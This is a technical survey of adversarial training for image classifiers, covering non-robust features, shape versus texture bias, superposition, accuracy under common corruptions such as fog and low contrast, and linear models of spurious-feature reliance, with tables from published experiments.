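| Standard, images built from the standard network | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

Standard training produced a partly robust network once the non-robust features no longer predicted anything. Much of the vulnerability must therefore come from the data and not from the training procedure alone. The network was still much less robust than an adversarially trained one, partly because the constructed images differ from the ordinary test images.

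The second experiment isolated the non-robust features. For example, Ilyas and colleagues might alter a photograph of a dog slightly until a standard network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". To a person, every image in the training set seems mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on these images correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 10% for guessing. It must have learned to recognise cats and the other classes from the slight alterations.

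In that version, the researchers had chosen each false label at random, and visible features could still have been slightly correlated with the labels. They therefore built another version with a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog a cat. A network that learned the visible features would then label dogs as cats and score below chance on the ordinary test. The trained network scored 43.7%. On a nine-category version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with the fixed rule. The alterations that fool one network are therefore informative enough to train another, and adversarial training discards that information.

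### Ten thousand weak features against one strong one

Tsipras and colleagues used a simple mathematical model to show what happens when a classifier has to choose between one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose each input has a label of +1 or −1 and 10,001 features. The strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Each of the 10,000 weak features is a random number with variance 1 whose mean is only 0.03 in the label's direction, so on its own it predicts the label hardly better than a coin toss.

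The average of the weak features, however, predicts the label very well. For inputs labelled +1, this average has mean 0.03 and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The mean is three standard deviations above zero, so the sign of the average matches the label about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that maximises accuracy will rely on the weak features and largely ignore the strong one.

If an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.06, they can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03, which lowers the accuracy of the average from 99.9% to about 0.1%. The strong feature moves from 1 to 0.94, which doesn't change its sign, so a classifier that uses only this feature keeps its 95% accuracy.

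A more sophisticated classifier can't avoid the problem. If an attacker shifts the weak features of an input labelled +1 whose strong feature is correct, the result looks just like an unaltered input labelled −1 whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier with 99.9% accuracy must label nearly all inputs of that kind −1, so it gets the altered one wrong. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier's error rate on unaltered data is r, its accuracy under this attack is at most 19r. A classifier with 99% accuracy on unaltered data therefore has at most 19% under attack, and one with 96% has at most 76%. More training data would not raise this limit. They also proved that, when the weak features are slightly stronger (a mean of at least 0.04 here), standard training of a linear classifier yields over 99% accuracy without the attack and under 1% with it, while adversarial training yields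 95% in both cases.

The calculation is the same whatever the features represent, so adversarial training keeps the strong feature, which is harder to disturb, whether or not it is relevant to the label. Suppose the strong feature is a frog's outline and the weak ones are traces of the camera that took the picture. Adversarial training then removes a set of superficial statistics and keeps the outline. But if the strong feature is a lawn and the weak ones are fine details of the frog's skin, it keeps the lawn and removes the details of the frog. If the classifiers in this second case are then used where lawns are no more common behind frogs than behind other animals, the accuracy of the adversarially trained one drops from 95% to 50%, while the standard one stays at 99.9%.

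Ilyas and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion from a more general model of two categories whose features vary and correlate in different ways. They showed that as the ℓ2 budget increases, the geometry of the ℓ2 norm gradually replaces the relationships found in the data. They described adversarial training as imposing a prior, a preference for some features that does not come from the data. Researchers choose the norm mainly because it makes scoring convenient, so apart from excluding what people cannot see, there is little reason for this preference to favour core features.

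Two papers raise objections to the frog model by questioning whether accuracy and robustness really conflict. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the model's attacker does not always produce proper adversarial examples. If an input labelled +1 already has a misleading strong feature, the attack makes all its features point to −1, and it is doubtful that +1 is still the right answer. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) finds that images of different categories in standard benchmarks lie far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust, and concludes that the conflict is not intrinsic to image classification. Better training methods might therefore avoid the loss of accuracy. However, neither objection shows how adversarial training could tell a lawn from a frog when both survive the attack.

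### More shape, less texture

Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested which visual cues networks still use after adversarial training. They compared adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks with standard ones on two collections of object photographs, Caltech-256 and Tiny ImageNet. They used style transfer to give each test photograph the texture of a randomly chosen painting while preserving most of the shapes in it. Because adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images, they also included a deliberately undertrained standard network as a control.

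The table shows accuracy in per cent for original images. For restyled images, it shows the share of originally correctly classified photographs that the network still classified correctly after restyling.

| Training | Caltech-256, original | Caltech-256, restyled | Tiny ImageNet, original | Tiny ImageNet, restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.3 | 16.8 | 72.0 | 7.3 |
| Standard, undertrained | 69.0 | 9.8 | 60.4 | 7.2 |
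| Adversarial, ℓ∞ budget 1/255 | 79.1 | 22.1 | 69.4 | 18.3 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 66.4 | 19.8 | 54.4 | 18.8 |

The adversarially trained networks kept more of their accuracy when the texture changed. Poor clean accuracy does not explain this effect, because the undertrained network did not show it. Training with the smallest perturbation budget produced nearly all of the effect and lowered clean accuracy by three to four points.

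Zhang and Zhu also damaged shape while preserving texture, by cutting photographs into tiles and shuffling them. In most of these tests, the adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy than the standard ones. Filtering gave the largest differences. On low-frequency versions of the Caltech-256 photographs, a standard network still correctly classified about 16% of the images it had originally got right, and an adversarially trained one about 71%. On high-frequency versions, the figures were about 17% and 4%. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) offers a mechanism. Adversarially trained networks develop smoother filters, the small pattern detectors that a convolutional network slides across an image. Smooth filters block pixel-level noise, and they would also block much fine texture.

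Adversarial training shifts networks towards shape only modestly. After restyling, even the best adversarially trained networks misclassified more than three-quarters of the photographs they had originally recognised. On Caltech-256, the network with the largest budget classified only about 13% of all test photographs correctly both before and after restyling, compared with 14% for the standard network, because it recognised so few of the originals. On Tiny ImageNet, the figures were 10% for the adversarially trained network and 5% for the standard one. The shift also depends on the attack used in training. Networks that Zhang and Zhu trained against spatial distortions, which bend an image rather than changing its pixels independently, were about as vulnerable to PGD as standard networks, and different pixels influenced their predictions.

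Later researchers mostly measured the shift with the cue-conflict images that Geirhos and Michaelis introduced, which combine the shape of one category with the texture of another. Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, extended the analysis to more architectures, including Transformers, and to both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training. They regarded a shift towards shape as favourable, because a network that learned textures from photographs will probably fail on sketches. *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) also reports the shift as an established effect, but adds that the loss of clean accuracy makes such models less attractive where nobody is attacking them.

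The usual score on cue-conflict images needs careful reading. It is

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture),

where N_shape and N_texture count the images that a network classified by shape and by texture. Images that it assigned to neither category drop out. A network that gives 600 shape answers and 200 texture answers on 1,000 images scores 75%, and so does one that gives 30 and 10 and gets the other 960 wrong. A high score therefore does not show that a network recognises shapes well, which is a particular problem for networks whose general accuracy has fallen.

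Researchers have also found faults in the images. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows examples in which the supposed texture contains outlines of the object it came from. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed the conflicting texture from the background and left it only on the object. Changing the images alone raised ordinary networks' shape scores by as much as training on restyled images would have. Zhang and Zhu's results do not depend on this score, and their tile-shuffling and filtering tests agree with their tests on restyled photographs. Their results remain the better evidence that adversarial training changes which cues a network uses.

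### Non-robust features that belong to the object

The experiments by Ilyas and colleagues do not show what non-robust features respond to. These features might be artefacts of the dataset, unrelated to the object, or small pieces of things that people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers or the texture of a dog's nose. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, designed an experiment to distinguish between these possibilities.

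They trained a network on seemingly mislabelled images, with random false labels, so that it could learn almost nothing except non-robust features. They then tested it on images rebuilt from the features of an adversarially trained network, in which only robust features should predict the label. If non-robust features were separate artefacts, the network could do no better than guess. On CIFAR-10 it scored 21% to 23%, depending on the budget used to build the test images, against 10% for guessing. On nine-category ImageNet it scored 24% to 31%, against 11% for guessing.

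Springer and colleagues concluded that many non-robust features are entangled with robust ones, meaning that they respond to parts of the same patterns. To rule out leaked visible information, they repeated the test with false labels assigned by a fixed rule. Under that rule, leaked information should push accuracy below chance. Accuracy was 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10, only slightly above chance, and 22% to 24% on ImageNet. A standard network scored between 56% and 80% on the same rebuilt images. The experiment shows that entangled features exist, but not what share of non-robust features they make up.

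Because of entanglement, adversarial training can remove useful features along with superficial ones. Whiskers are a core feature of a cat, but if a small change to the pixels can erase them, the training discourages the network from using them, just as it would with a camera artefact. Springer and colleagues suspected that larger perturbation budgets make a network ignore more useful features, which would help explain the fall in clean accuracy.

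Another advantage of small budgets is that they seem to favour features that many networks share and discard those peculiar to one network. A standard network scored 58% on images rebuilt from another standard network's features, but about 80% on images rebuilt from the features of a network with slight adversarial training (an ℓ2 budget of 1/16). This also helps attackers. Adversarial examples computed on a slightly robust network were far more successful at making other networks give a chosen wrong answer.

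### Other explanations of adversarial examples

If adversarial examples do not come from predictive patterns, the account of what adversarial training removes may be incomplete. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that vulnerability can have other causes. They cited adversarial examples by Preetum Nakkiran that do not exploit non-robust features, and a new network cannot learn to classify from these examples. According to *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), Nakkiran proposed that adversarial examples can be "bugs" caused by limited data, overfitting or labelling errors.

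*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are as useful as they seem. If they were as useful as ordinary image features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. According to the summary in *On the Computational Entanglement*, the paper found that non-robust features may work in supervised learning, where a network trains on labels, but do poorly in self-supervised learning, which uses no labels, and when researchers transfer them to new tasks. A feature that helps only with the labelled task it came from is more like a superficial statistic than a core feature. On this evidence, removing non-robust features loses less useful information than the accuracies reported by Ilyas and colleagues suggest.

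A more recent explanation looks inside the network. Gorton and Lewis, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), attribute adversarial examples to superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has dimensions. A ResNet-18 network trained on ImageNet, for instance, distinguishes 1,000 categories using a layer with 512 dimensions. The features cannot all have separate directions, so they interfere. If feature i has strength a_i and direction v_i, then the network's reading of feature j is

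a_j + Σ_{i ≠ j} a_i (v_i · v_j),

where the sum is interference from the other features. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) explains that few features are active in a natural image, which keeps the sum small, but that an attacker can activate combinations that never occur naturally. Suppose that twenty features each overlap with feature j by 0.1. If an attacker raises all twenty to a strength of 0.5, the network reads feature j as having strength 1, although it is absent from the image.

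Under this explanation, an attack can succeed without using any pattern that predicts the wrong label. Gorton and Lewis also found that adversarial training reduces superposition. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects this to the account by Ilyas and colleagues, explaining that adversarial training makes a network abandon non-robust features, so it has fewer features to fit into the same space. He found that the abandoned features had, on average, interfered with others more than the remaining features did. How much a feature interferes with others depends on how the network stores it, so this criterion could also remove a cat's whiskers and keep a superficial feature such as the lawn.

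## Noise, fog and contrast: gains and losses on corrupted images

Gilmer and Hendrycks took their evidence of harm from CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark that Hendrycks had helped create. It consists of the CIFAR-10 test photographs with common corruptions such as noise, blur, snow, fog and low contrast, each at five levels of severity. Researchers normally train networks on ordinary photographs and use the corrupted ones only for testing. ImageNet-C is the equivalent benchmark for ImageNet photographs.

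Adversarial training helps with some corruptions and hurts with others. Yin and colleagues proposed that this happens because it teaches a network to ignore fine detail, which noise disturbs, and rely more on broad areas of light and colour, which fog disturbs.

### Testing one frequency at a time

To find out which frequencies a network is sensitive to, Yin and colleagues drew what they called a Fourier heat map:

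1. Choose one frequency and make a striped pattern U that contains only that frequency, with an ℓ2 norm of 1.
2. Multiply the pattern by a fixed strength v, then add it to each test photograph or subtract it, at random.
3. Measure the network's error rate on the altered photographs.
4. Repeat for every frequency, and plot the error rates as colours on a grid with the lowest frequencies in the middle.

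A photograph x therefore becomes

x + r · v · U, with r = +1 or −1.

Every pattern has the same ℓ2 norm (4 on CIFAR-10), so any difference in error rate comes from the frequency. An attacker with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 could reach an ℓ2 norm of only about 1.7 on images of this size, so the patterns behind the heat map are much larger than the changes used in adversarial training.

The standard network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network did far better at high frequencies but slightly worse at the lowest ones. This weakness was clearer in a second test, in which Yin and colleagues added random noise with a norm of 8 only within a chosen range of frequencies. The adversarially trained network had more than twice the standard network's error rate when the noise occupied a narrow band at the lowest frequencies, but it was far more accurate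 when the noise occupied only high frequencies.

Successful attacks also shifted towards low frequencies after adversarial training. Perturbations that fooled the standard network contained more high-frequency energy than natural images do, whereas the spectrum of those that fooled the adversarially trained network resembled that of natural images.

These tests support the claim that adversarial training makes a network more sensitive to some patterns and less sensitive to others. They do not show that the patterns are superficial, because low frequencies contain information about both the lawn behind a frog and the frog's overall shape.

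The results may also differ on other images. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found that a network's sensitivity to different frequencies depends on the dataset and the architecture as well as the training method. They measured sensitivity without adding noise, by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, applying the Fourier transform to it, and recording the share of its power in each frequency band. This works because the transformed gradient is also the gradient with respect to the strength of each wave. The gradient describes the effect of very small changes, whereas the heat map uses large ones.

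### Results on fifteen corruptions

Corruptions mix many frequencies, so Yin and colleagues calculated how much of each one lies in fine detail. If C(x) is the corrupted version of a photograph x, and H is a filter that keeps only high frequencies, the share is

‖H(C(x) − x)‖² / ‖C(x) − x‖².

Random noise has a high share of high frequencies because it spreads evenly over all frequencies. Blur also has a fairly high share, because it mainly removes detail. Fog and low contrast have low shares. Lowering the contrast moves every pixel towards the average brightness, so the difference between the original and the altered picture is a faded negative of the original and, like it, consists mostly of low frequencies.

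Adversarial training generally helped more when this share was higher. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the five severities. The last column is for an otherwise standard network trained and tested on images with their high frequencies filtered out.

| Test images | Standard training | Adversarial training | Difference in points | Standard training with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
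| Unaltered | 96.3 | 87.3 | −9.0 | 92.4 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 72.6 | −17.3 | 81.9 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 87.1 | −7.9 | 90.0 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 77.0 | −5.3 | 69.2 |
| JPEG compression | 80.1 | 85.4 | +5.3 | 84.1 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 82.8 | +15.0 | 74.5 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.2 | +23.4 | 87.7 |
| All 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 81.0 | +3.7 | 83.0 |

The adversarially trained network was more accurate on eight corruptions and less accurate on seven. However, it also lost nine points on unaltered photographs, so a fall of nine points or less on a corruption could reflect this general loss of accuracy rather than a particular weakness to that corruption. In this table, fog is the only corruption on which accuracy fell by more than nine points. On contrast, it fell by about five.

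The blurring filter supports the frequency explanation. It involves no attacks and only removes fine detail, yet, like adversarial training, it lowered accuracy under fog and low contrast and raised it under noise and blur. It had a better overall average than adversarial training and lost less than half as much accuracy on unaltered images. A developer who cares only about corruptions of this kind would have done better with the filter.

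### Average accuracy and mean corruption error

The same results look worse on another common measure, mean corruption error (mCE). For each corruption, researchers divide the network's error rate by that of a baseline network. They then average these ratios:

mCE = (1/K) · Σₖ (error of the network on corruption k / error of the baseline on corruption k),

where K is the number of corruptions. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100, so the baseline scores 100 and lower is better. With the standard network as the baseline, the adversarially trained one scored 108. It was therefore 8% worse by this measure, although its average accuracy was 3.7 points higher.

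Brightness and fog account for the contradiction. The standard network misclassified 5.1% of the brightened photographs and the adversarially trained network misclassified 13.0%, a ratio of 2.55. The ratio for fog is 2.73. The ratios for the other 13 corruptions average 0.84, so on those alone the adversarially trained network would look clearly better. A ratio can't fall below zero, but it can rise without limit where the baseline makes few errors. On glass blur, for example, the adversarially trained network gained 23 points, but its ratio of 0.46 was only 0.54 below the baseline's 1.

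Average accuracy is the share of correct answers a user would get if all the corruptions were equally common. Mean corruption error gives extra weight to failures on corruptions that a standard network handles well. In real use, corruptions occur in other proportions, and some photographs are clear. Adversarial training lowers accuracy by 9.0 points on clear photographs and raises it by an average of 3.7 points on corrupted ones, so if the corruptions in the table are equally common, it raises overall accuracy only when at least about 71% of the photographs are corrupted. In a foggy place, it would not raise overall accuracy at any percentage.

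### The figure that Gilmer and Hendrycks gave for fog

Gilmer and Hendrycks wrote that adversarial training lowers accuracy under fog from 85.7% to 55.3%. Yin and colleagues gave almost the same two figures for the most severe contrast corruption. Both groups took their figures from *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, by Gilmer, Nicolas Ford and two others.

The detailed results of Ford and colleagues settle the matter. The figures belong to contrast, so Gilmer and Hendrycks attached them to the wrong corruption. The mistake doesn't weaken their argument, because the loss under the most severe fog was slightly larger:

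| Severity | Fog, standard | Fog, adversarial | Contrast, standard | Contrast, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.9 | 86.8 | 94.7 | 86.7 |
| 2 | 94.8 | 84.7 | 94.2 | 84.6 |
| 3 | 94.0 | 79.2 | 93.7 | 82.1 |
| 4 | 91.7 | 68.4 | 92.5 | 76.4 |
| 5 | 76.6 | 44.2 | 85.7 | 55.3 |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy by about eight points in the lightest fog, roughly the same as on unaltered photographs, and by 32 points in the heaviest. The figure that Gilmer and Hendrycks quoted therefore describes the most severe end of the scale. Averaged over all severities of fog, adversarial training lowered accuracy by about 18 points.

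The two papers report different results for contrast. The adversarially trained networks averaged 77.0% accuracy in both, but the standard network averaged 92.2% in the results of Ford and colleagues and 82.3% in those of Yin and colleagues. Neither paper explains the difference. With the higher figure, adversarial training lowers accuracy under low contrast by 15 points, far more than it does on unaltered photographs. The finding that the loss is smaller under low contrast therefore depends on a single standard network and may not hold in general.

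Low contrast could also hurt an adversarially trained network for a reason that has little to do with frequency. Suppose a bird differs from the sky by 0.20 on the brightness scale, and a loss of contrast shrinks the difference to 0.03. Training with a budget of 8/255 makes a network insensitive to changes of about that size. The network may fail to detect the bird for that reason, rather than because it relies on a superficial statistic. This would also explain why the damage grows so quickly with severity.

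### Why resisting small attacks helps against noise

The gains under noise need an explanation too, because noise changes an image far more than an attack within the training budget does. Ford and colleagues explained them with the simplest kind of classifier, a linear one, whose decision boundary is a flat surface. If random noise with standard deviation σ makes the classifier wrong on a fraction μ of noisy copies of an image, the nearest error lies at the distance

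d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%. The nearest error is then at a distance of 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 photograph is at a distance of 5.54, more than twenty times as far away. Noise goes in a random direction and seldom heads straight for the boundary, whereas an attacker can take the shortest route.

Moving the boundary away from an image therefore protects it against both adversarial perturbations and noise. Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, but when Ford and colleagues measured the distance to the nearest error and how much noise the network could tolerate for several image classifiers, most images fell close to the line that the flat-boundary formula predicts. Adversarial training raised both quantities.

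They found one exception, on handwritten digits, where the adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues did worse than a standard one under random noise. Its accuracy fell from 98.4% on unaltered digits to 78.2% under Gaussian noise, while the standard network kept 96.9%. With pepper noise, which scatters dots over the image, it fell to 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for the standard network. The adversarially trained network appears to have learned to treat each pixel as either black or white, which cancels small changes but doesn't protect against large ones. This is close to what Gilmer and Hendrycks feared, a trick that works against the attack used in training but fails elsewhere.

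Ford and colleagues also trained networks on random noise instead of attacks. On CIFAR-10-C, these networks gained even more accuracy under noise than adversarially trained networks did, and lost even more under fog and low contrast. In the most severe contrast test, a network trained on mild noise was 19.4% accurate, against 55.3% for the adversarially trained network. The losses therefore seem to come from learning to ignore small, fine-grained changes, whether adversarial or random.

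### Smaller perturbation budgets

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, replied that earlier researchers had wrongly relied on published networks, whose budgets were chosen to resist attacks and had not been adjusted for corruptions. Kireev and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with many budgets and compared their average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Standard training gave 74.5%, the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 gave 73.8%, and a budget of 1/255 gave 82.7%.

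They attributed the difference to the large budget, which lowers accuracy on clean photographs so much that accuracy on corrupted ones falls too. With the budget of 1/255, clean accuracy fell only from 95.1% to 93.3%. By the same calculation as before, adversarial training then gives a net gain in accuracy once about 18% of the photographs are corrupted, rather than 71%.

Training against attacks with a small ℓ2 budget did slightly better still. The table shows the effect of increasing that budget, with accuracy in per cent:

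| ℓ2 budget | Gaussian noise | Fog | Contrast | All 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 47.1 | 88.5 | 76.4 | 74.6 |
| 0.01 | 59.6 | 86.7 | 72.3 | 78.2 |
| 0.1 | 83.4 | 77.5 | 63.5 | 83.4 |
| 0.5 | 83.8 | 61.5 | 50.5 | 79.4 |
| 1.0 | 78.4 | 54.1 | 44.0 | 73.7 |

Accuracy under fog and low contrast fell with every increase in the budget, starting with the smallest. At the best budget, 0.1, the network lost 11 points in fog and 13 under low contrast, but only 1.5 on unaltered photographs, so a general loss of accuracy can't explain the larger drops. Kireev and colleagues have answered the claim that adversarial training fails on corrupted images overall, but their results confirm the specific losses that Gilmer and Hendrycks pointed to.

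Kireev and colleagues also reported that ℓ2 adversarial training helped with every type of corruption (noise, blur, weather and digital), but averaging their individual figures for snow, frost, fog and brightness gives a slight drop in accuracy for weather, from 86.3% to 85.8%. The network improved on 12 of the 15 corruptions, all except fog, contrast and brightness.

A training budget of 0.1 helps a surprising amount, given that the corruptions in the benchmark typically have ℓ2 norms of 2 to 10. The geometry that Ford and colleagues described could explain this, since pushing the boundary away a little in the worst direction can move it much further in a random one. Training on random noise has a drawback that adversarial training lacks. When Kireev and colleagues trained a network only on noise of one strength, it partly overfitted to that noise, doing best at nearly that strength and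 having a higher loss on cleaner images. Mixing in unaltered images reduced the problem and raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%.

Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, also found that small budgets work best. Their ResNet-18 networks reached 66.0% on CIFAR-10-C with standard training, 82.0% with a budget of 2/255, 75.5% with 8/255 and 69.4% with 12/255. Even the usual budget of 8/255 brought a large gain, but their standard network was much less accurate than those in the other two papers, which makes any improvement look larger. Across the three papers, researchers using 8/255 reported a loss of about one point, a gain of four and a gain of nearly ten. With budgets of 1/255 or 2/255, the gain was at least eight points in both papers that tried them.

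The benefit nearly disappears on larger photographs. Kireev and colleagues repeated the experiment on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet categories. They again searched for the best perturbation budget, but average accuracy on corrupted images rose only from 47.5% with standard training to 47.7% with ℓ∞ training and 48.4% with ℓ2 training. Accuracy on clean images also hardly changed.

These small differences may partly depend on how the files were saved. Kireev and colleagues used the published ImageNet-C images, which are compressed JPEG files. Ford and colleagues had found that compression alone can greatly change the results. On severely noisy images, one of their networks was 57% accurate before compression and 10% after it, although people can hardly see the difference. Training on noise lowered accuracy in the most severe fog by 11 points when they applied the fog directly, but by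 fewer than three on the compressed files, so a benchmark of compressed images can miss some of this loss.

Kireev and colleagues chose their budgets using the same 15 corruptions on which they reported accuracy, which is a possible objection to these results. When they chose again using four other corruptions, they got the same budgets in all but one case, and in that case accuracy on the 15 corruptions stayed the same. However, the four were similar in kind to the 15, so this check provides little evidence about conditions outside the benchmark.

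Adversarial training also improved calibration on CIFAR-10-C, meaning that the networks' confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The average gap between the two was 16.6 percentage points after standard training and 10.5 after ℓ2 adversarial training. On ImageNet-100-C, ℓ2 training narrowed the gap slightly, from 10.0 to 9.4, but ℓ∞ training widened it to 12.4.

### Where the frequency explanation falls short

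Training on low-frequency noise made a network less accurate in fog at every severity, although it should have helped if fog does its damage through low frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained the network on "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as the fog corruption. The network became more robust to individual low-frequency waves, as expected, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%.

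Yin and colleagues suggested that high and low frequencies are not interchangeable. Natural photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so a network can ignore fine detail and still recognise objects, but it can't easily ignore low frequencies. A frequency spectrum records how strong each wave is but not how the waves line up, so fog and fog noise can share a spectrum and still look quite different. The frequency of a corruption therefore helps predict where adversarial training will do harm, but it doesn't show developers how to prevent that harm.

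Training on other corruptions did not solve the problem either. Yin and colleagues trained networks on nearly all the corruptions in the benchmark, then tested them on one they had left out. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 90.2% on the contrast corruption, but by less than one point on fog.

AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations that its developers chose to maximise clean accuracy, did much better. Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast transformations, because those corruptions appear in the benchmark, and trained a network on the rest. The network averaged 86.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, with 94.6% in fog and 95.3% under low contrast, and its mean corruption error was 64. Compared with standard training, accuracy rose under every kind of noise and fell on only one of the 15 corruptions, pixelation, from 73.2% to 70.7%. Clean accuracy rose slightly, to 96.9%.

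Robustness to noise and robustness to fog can therefore go together, and the losses in fog come from the particular way adversarial training changes a network. AdvProp, a variant of adversarial training, provides further evidence. It trains on both unaltered and adversarial images, normalises the two kinds separately, and afterwards uses only the normalisation settings for unaltered images. In experiments by Kireev and colleagues, it matched ordinary ℓ∞ adversarial training on CIFAR-10-C overall, with 82.9% accuracy. It reached 88.2% in fog, almost the same as standard training, but still lost about eight points under low contrast.

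On ImageNet-100, AugMix, which blends several altered versions of each training photograph, raised accuracy on corrupted images from 47.5% to 52.3%, more than five times the gain from ℓ2 adversarial training. Some of its transformations resemble the test corruptions, which may inflate the gain. Yin and colleagues gave a similar warning about AutoAugment. Their network trained with it was less robust than the standard one at some frequencies, and they expected that researchers would have to keep changing the benchmarks to find such weaknesses.

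## Why adversarial training can increase reliance on backgrounds

Researchers can test whether adversarial training makes a network rely more on superficial statistics by changing the backgrounds of photographs. They can move a duck from a lake to a forest without changing the duck, so its label stays correct. Corrupting photographs with fog or low contrast is a less direct test and can't give a clear answer, because it affects the object as well as its surroundings.

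Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that networks trained against ℓ2 attacks nearly always relied on backgrounds more than standard networks did. Adversarial training favours features that are hard to disturb, but they also showed mathematically that a spurious feature can gain weight even when it is as easy to disturb as a core feature. This happens because a model that uses more features forces the attacker to spread a limited perturbation budget over all of them.

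### A linear model with core and spurious features

Moayeri and colleagues studied linear regression, in which a model predicts a number Y from a weighted sum of features. They assumed that the true relationship is

Y = ⟨X, θ*⟩ + W,

where X is the list of features, θ* is the list of true weights, ⟨X, θ*⟩ is the sum of each feature times its weight, and W is random noise. The features and the noise follow normal distributions. Every spurious feature has a true weight of zero. It is correlated with the core features, and therefore with Y, but it tells a model nothing that the core features don't. Given enough data, standard training would find θ* and ignore the spurious features.

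Adversarial training instead looks for weights θ that minimise

L(θ) = E [ max_{‖δ‖_p ≤ ε} (Y − ⟨X + δ, θ⟩)² ].

An alteration δ changes the prediction by ⟨δ, θ⟩. The largest change an attacker can cause within the budget is ε‖θ‖_q, where ‖θ‖_q is the dual norm of the weights, given by 1/p + 1/q = 1. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are each other's duals. The attacker pushes the prediction in whichever direction adds to the existing error, so the worst squared error is

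(|Y − ⟨X, θ⟩| + ε‖θ‖_q)².

Averaged over all inputs, this becomes

L(θ) = c₂σ_θ² + (c₁σ_θ + ε‖θ‖_q)²,

where σ_θ² is the average squared error without an attack, c₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, and c₂ = 1 − c₁² ≈ 0.36. Adversarial training therefore tries to lower two quantities at once, the ordinary error and the dual norm of the weights. The true weights give the lowest ordinary error, but other weights can have a smaller dual norm. Nothing in the formula favours core features for their own sake.

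### An illustration with two features

A simplified example shows how the dual norm can favour a spurious feature. Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature both equal s in every training example, and s is also the number to predict. A model with weights (1, 0) uses only the core feature, and a model with weights (½, ½) uses both. Both predict s exactly, so standard training has no reason to prefer either. An attacker with budget ε, however, can change their predictions by different amounts:

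| Attack | Dual norm | Weights (1, 0) | Weights (½, ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | ℓ2 | ε | 0.71ε |
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞ | ε | 0.5ε |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ε | ε |

Under the ℓ2 norm, an attacker uses the whole budget on the core feature when attacking the first model. The best attack on the second model changes each feature by 0.71ε, which moves the prediction by only 0.71ε. Under the ℓ1 norm, the budget limits the sum of the changes, and each unit of change moves the second model's prediction by only half a unit. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker can change every feature by ε, so the second model has no advantage.

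The ℓ∞ result changes if the spurious feature is larger, for example 3s. A model can then predict s by giving the spurious feature a weight of ⅓ and ignoring the core feature. An ℓ∞ attacker can move this prediction by only ε/3, compared with ε for the model that uses the core feature alone. Adversarial training with the ℓ∞ norm therefore also favours the spurious feature.

Now suppose the spurious feature changes sign after deployment while the core feature still equals s. The model with weights (1, 0) still predicts s. The model with weights (½, ½) predicts 0, because the two features cancel. The model that relies only on the larger spurious feature predicts −s.

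Real spurious features are not perfectly correlated with core ones. For one core and one spurious feature with correlation ρ, where the spurious feature is k times as large, the formula for L(θ) gives a simple rule. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, the spurious feature receives some weight whenever ρ is positive, unless the budget is so large that the model learns nothing. Under ℓ∞ attacks, it receives weight only if

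k · ρ > 1.

A spurious feature three times as large as the core feature therefore receives weight only if its correlation is above one third. A spurious feature no larger than the core feature receives no weight.

Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with two core and three spurious features. They measured reliance as the spurious features' share of the squared weights. This share rose with the attack budget under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, but under ℓ∞ attacks it rose only after they scaled up the spurious features. Under ℓ1 attacks with large budgets, it levelled off at three fifths, the proportion of spurious features. The dual norm for ℓ1 attacks is the largest single weight, so a strong penalty on it pushes all the weights towards the same value.

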